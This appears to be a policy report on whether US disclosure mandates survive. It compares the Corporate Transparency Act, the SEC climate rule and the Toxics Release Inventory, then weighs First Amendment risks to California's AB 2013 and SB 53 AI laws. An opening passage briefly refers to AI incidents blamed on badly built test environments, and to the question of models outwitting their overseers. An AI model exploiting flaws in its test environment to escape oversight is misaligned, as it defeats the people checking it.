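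*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, criticizes the limited scope of voluntary investigations like the one into the Hugging Face attack. It does not present mandatory rules as a complete solution either. OpenAI notified European Union authorities about the attack, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that Congress could plausibly create an incident-reporting system. He attributes the recent failures to badly built test environments, which long-standing cybersecurity standards could have prevented, rather than to models outwitting the people in charge. If he is right, even short mandatory reports could help other developers check their own test environments for the same faults.

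A reporting law could coexist with voluntary testing. In autumn 2024, BIS was collecting answers to its compulsory survey while the AI Safety Institute tested new models under its first two voluntary agreements.

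## How other American disclosure mandates have fared in court and under new administrations

The AI reporting duties are too recent to show what makes such a duty last, but other disclosure mandates offer some evidence. Three useful examples are a 2021 law on who owns companies, a 2024 rule on climate risks and a 1986 law on toxic chemicals. Only the 1986 law still works as intended. These cases were hand-picked, are well documented and include two recent political fights, so they don't show how often disclosure mandates fail. They leave out mandates such as nutrition labels, which have lasted for decades without making much news.

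| | Company ownership | Climate risks | Toxic chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal footing | Corporate Transparency Act, 2021 | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule of March 2024, under general powers | Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, 1986 |
| Main pressure | Small-business groups, then a new administration | Business groups and Republican-led states, then new commissioners | Industry complaints about paperwork |
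| Outcome | Treasury exempted US companies in March 2025 | The SEC suspended the rule in April 2024 and stopped defending it in March 2025 | An agency cut reporting in 2006, and Congress reversed the cut in 2009 |
| Status in early December 2026 | Covers foreign companies only; 20 states and the District of Columbia are suing | Repeal proposed, apparently not final | In force |

### How the Treasury exempted nearly every company from the ownership law

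Congress enacted the Corporate Transparency Act on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill, overriding a veto that President Trump had based on other parts of the bill. The act requires companies to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who owns or controls them, so that investigators can trace money hidden in shell companies.

In December 2024, a few weeks before most companies had to report under the Corporate Transparency Act, a federal judge in Texas blocked the act nationwide. Another Texas judge issued a similar order in January. The government got both orders lifted by 18 February 2025, allowing enforcement, but twelve days later the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the act against US citizens or domestic companies. FinCEN's interim final rule, *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), then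 exempted every company created in the United States.

The Treasury did this using a power Congress gave it in the act. The act exempts 23 kinds of company by name, and lets the Treasury Secretary exempt "any entity or class of entities" if the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security agree in writing. They must find that reports from those companies would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" to investigators.

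The Treasury's case on cost had some force. FinCEN had estimated that the first reports would take $21.7 billion worth of labour in the first year. Spread over the 32.6 million companies it expected to cover, that is

$21.7 billion ÷ 32.6 million companies ≈ $670 per company,

a noticeable sum for a small shop with nothing to hide.

The finding that the reports were not very useful is harder to accept. In the same notice, FinCEN acknowledged that in 2022 the Treasury had called the lack of timely ownership information a key weakness in its defences against money laundering. FinCEN also conceded that it had not yet been able to do the analysis needed to estimate the value of the information it was giving up. It skipped prior public comment, saying that companies faced a 21 March deadline, but it had set that deadline itself and could have postponed it for most companies until January 2026.

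In December 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the Corporate Transparency Act. It ruled that Congress could pass the act under the Commerce Clause and that the act did not authorise unreasonable searches (Hardy, Granwell and Danch, 2025, *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of Corporate Transparency Act*). Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Transparency Act Block Lifted After Trump Rule Shakeup* (2025) reports that the court also lifted an order protecting members of a small-business association. But the Treasury had already exempted domestic companies, so they still did not have to report after the ruling.

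In August 2026 the Treasury made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete what US owners had already reported, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). The exemption covers 99.9 percent of businesses and the deletion is due by February 2027, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026). A later administration could restore the reporting duty, but it would have to collect the information again.

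Illinois and Oregon led the lawsuit that the states filed on 27 October. The states argue that FinCEN cannot use its power to grant exemptions to excuse almost everyone Congress meant to cover. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that domestic companies might have to report again if the states win, and that it is unclear whether FinCEN has started deleting records.

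Business groups still want the act itself struck down, probably because they worry that a future Treasury Secretary could end the exemption. In May 2026, more than 90 trade associations asked the government to support Supreme Court review, according to the S Corporation Association's *Main Street Supports SCOTUS Review of CTA* (2026). When the Court's term ended that summer, it had not said whether it would hear either of the two pending cases, according to Leddy's *Corporate Transparency Act challenges still pending as SCOTUS term wraps up*.

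A federal AI reporting law with a similar exemption clause would be almost as easy to nullify as the 2023 order was. California's SB 53 has no such clause; only the legislature can change which developers it covers.

### A climate rule that never produced a report

The SEC, which regulates the stock market, adopted its climate rule in March 2024. It relied on its general power to require information that protects investors, under laws from 1933 and 1934 that don't mention the climate. Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Disclosure Rule* (2026) lists what companies would have had to report, including their greenhouse gas emissions, how they managed climate risks, and how severe weather affected their accounts.

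The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other opponents sued at once. The SEC suspended the rule on 4 April 2024 to let the courts decide, and in March 2025, under new leadership, it voted to stop defending the rule. Most commissioners believed the SEC had lacked the authority to issue it, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, but they took no steps to repeal it. In July 2025 they asked the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court hearing the case, to decide it anyway.

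A ruling against the rule would have saved the SEC the work of repealing it and made it harder for a later commission to issue another. Instead, the judges paused the case in September until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or defended it, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Regulatory Climate Shift* (2025).

The SEC proposed repealing its climate disclosure rule in May 2026, more than two years after adopting it. The SEC (2026) called the requirements "overly burdensome and costly" and wanted to return to requiring information that matters financially to investors. A group of state financial officers welcomed the proposal, which West Kentucky Star's *Financial officers applaud climate rule rescission* says would save companies an estimated $7.9 billion.

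Public pension managers, who would have used the reports, asked the SEC to keep the rule because companies do not always provide this information without it (Chemnick 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*). But no company had ever had to file a report under the rule, so the managers could not point to an investment decision that the reports had improved. Defenders of the AI diffusion rule also had no results to point to, because BIS dropped it two days before companies had to comply.

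### The toxic chemicals register

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of chemical pollution, in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories and other sites in listed industries must report every year how much of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and ground.

Congress put the main details in the statute. A site with at least ten full-time employees must generally report a chemical if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must publish the figures in a computer database, which was an unusual requirement in 1986.

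The EPA released the first figures in 1989, and newspapers printed lists of the worst local polluters. A 1995 study by the economist James Hamilton found that companies in the data lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value the day the figures came out. Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 percent. Over roughly the next decade, reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by almost half, though some of that drop came from other regulations and from changes in how companies estimated their emissions.

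Under President George W. Bush, the EPA weakened the register in 2006 by letting more sites file a short form that left out the quantities released. About a dozen states sued, and in 2009 Congress ordered the EPA to restore the old requirements.

### Why the register lasted

*Full Disclosure* (2007), a study of American disclosure policies by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, offers an explanation of why some mandates outlast others. The companies that must disclose are usually few and organised and know what it costs them, while the people who benefit are many and scattered, and each gains only a little. Legislators often pass a mandate after a scandal or disaster, and once public attention fades, the companies have the stronger motive to keep lobbying. A mandate is more likely to last if organised groups use the information and defend it, or if some companies benefit from disclosing.

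According to the same research, people use information when it fits into decisions they already make. Investors read company accounts before buying shares, for example, and Congress tightened the rules on those accounts after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Few families check the toxics register before buying a house, but journalists, environmental groups and state officials used it regularly, and by 2006 they had 17 years of published figures to defend.

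The other two mandates had hardly any such users. FinCEN began opening its confidential ownership database to federal agencies only in 2024. The states now suing to save it include some whose law enforcement agencies hoped to use it, which fits the theory.

A light reporting burden is a weaker explanation for why some mandates lasted. The EPA has estimated that a full form for one chemical takes about 36 hours, and companies file tens of thousands of forms a year, so the register takes well over a million hours a year. BIS expected its quarterly AI reports to take only 5,000 hours, yet that mandate failed. The burden probably did more damage to the ownership law, because it fell on millions of small businesses with political influence in every congressional district.

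Detailed statutory text helped, but the ownership law was detailed too. The laws differ in how much they let the agency change. The EPA may raise the quantities that trigger a report, but the reports must still cover a "substantial majority" of a chemical's total releases. Congress set no such minimum when it gave the Treasury power to exempt companies.

The register's timing was also lucky. Ronald Reagan signed the law and his vice president succeeded him, so the figures had been public for more than three years before the White House changed parties in 1993. Companies began reporting their owners only a year before Trump returned to office, and the 2023 order was less than 15 months old by then.

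### When a reporting duty becomes compelled speech

The ownership and climate mandates failed because federal officials abandoned them. California's officials defend their disclosure laws, so a company that wants to avoid complying has to win in court. A Commerce Clause challenge is hard to win, and the company's other main argument is that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment.

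Courts are lenient toward laws that require businesses to disclose facts about what they sell. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to disclose this. Under the *Zauderer* test, a state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's goods or services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome.

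If the test does not apply, the state has to prove much more. For other commercial speech, it generally has to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest without restricting or compelling more speech than necessary. For speech on public issues, the law must usually pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and narrow tailoring. Few laws survive strict scrutiny, so whether a mandate is upheld depends largely on how a judge classifies the statement it requires.

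An appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied the lenient test narrowly in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015). Congress had told companies to investigate whether minerals in their products financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Companies that could not rule this out had to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The judges struck down this requirement by two votes to one. They held that the lenient test covered only advertising and labelling at the point of sale, and that the statement was also controversial because it implied that a company shared the blame for a war. Companies still had to investigate their suppliers and file reports.

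*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to SB 53 because it concerned reports to California's Attorney General. A 2022 state law required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and on what they did about such posts. A district judge thought the lenient test applied and refused to block the law, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed. It reasoned that a company explaining what it counts as hate speech is giving an opinion on a political controversy, even when describing its own policy. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those parts, but companies still have to publish their terms of service.

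### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The Ninth Circuit is now considering its first major case on AI disclosure, which concerns California's AB 2013. The law, which Newsom signed in September 2024, requires developers to publish information about the data they used to train any generative AI system available to Californians. The trial court described this as a "high-level summary" that addresses twelve listed topics, as quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). An illustrator could learn where a developer got a dataset and when it was collected, but *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works.

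xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its datasets were valuable because competitors did not know about them, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments.

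xAI's trade-secret claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking property without compensation. A helpful precedent for xAI is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made tobacco companies' ingredient lists public. But a list of every ingredient in a cigarette brand reveals more than a general description of a dataset, so the strength of xAI's claim depends on how much detail California demands.

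On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he did not rule that the law was constitutional.

xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). California replied that the law served an important public interest in transparency. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, took the state's side on the speech claim. In Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, it argues that governments need room to require accurate and useful information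 about commercial products. The appeals court took up xAI's request on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI.

California's early win is weak evidence of how the appeal will end, since the state also won at first in *X Corp. v. Bonta* before losing on appeal. Still, AB 2013 should be easier to defend than the social media law, because the source of a dataset is a fact about a product, whereas the definition of hate speech is a matter of opinion. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that nobody can comply.

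### Which SB 53 duties are most exposed

Nobody appears to have brought a First Amendment case against SB 53 by early December 2026. If a developer did, both sides would have something to say about each of the main duties:

| Duty | Developer's argument | California's answer | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about a new model | The lenient test covers only advertising and labels | These are plain facts about a product on offer | Low |
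| Reports of critical safety incidents | The developer must explain why its own conduct fits the state's definition | Companies routinely report accidents, and these reports are confidential | Low to moderate |
| Published safety framework | The state chooses the subjects, some of them disputed | The developer chooses the policies and the words | Moderate |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | The developer must give an opinion on a public controversy | The developer is reporting tests of its own product | Highest |

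The risk summaries are the most vulnerable to legal challenge because experts disagree about whether AI models could cause catastrophes. A developer that doesn't believe the danger is real still has to discuss it, using the legislators' definition. Its lawyers would compare this to making a social media company explain its views on extremism.

They could also cite *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess how their services might harm children, even though the state argued that the assessments were confidential. California therefore cannot count on confidentiality to defend its requirement that AI developers submit quarterly summaries of the risks from using their own models internally.

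However, the same ruling contains California's best answer. The judges objected because businesses had to assess the risk that children would see harmful content, which drew them into judging other people's speech. They suggested that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be acceptable. Assessing whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent is much more like assessing a chemical hazard than judging which opinions children should read.

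SB 53 also avoids the main fault in the conflict minerals rule, because it does not require developers to condemn their own product in a prescribed phrase. A developer can publish its test results and conclude that the risk is negligible, provided it does not mislead anyone. California would probably defend most of the law successfully, though the risk summaries are the part most likely to be struck down. The trade-secret argument is weaker against SB 53 than against AB 2013, because only SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets.

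The AB 2013 appeal could change these odds. If the Ninth Circuit rules for xAI because the lenient test applies only to advertising and labels, developers could use the same reasoning against SB 53's frameworks and model reports. A ruling for xAI based only on trade secrets would do little to weaken SB 53.

A developer could challenge SB 53 in court without suing first. It could stop publishing a risk summary, wait for the Attorney General to seek a fine of up to $1 million, and raise the First Amendment as a defence.
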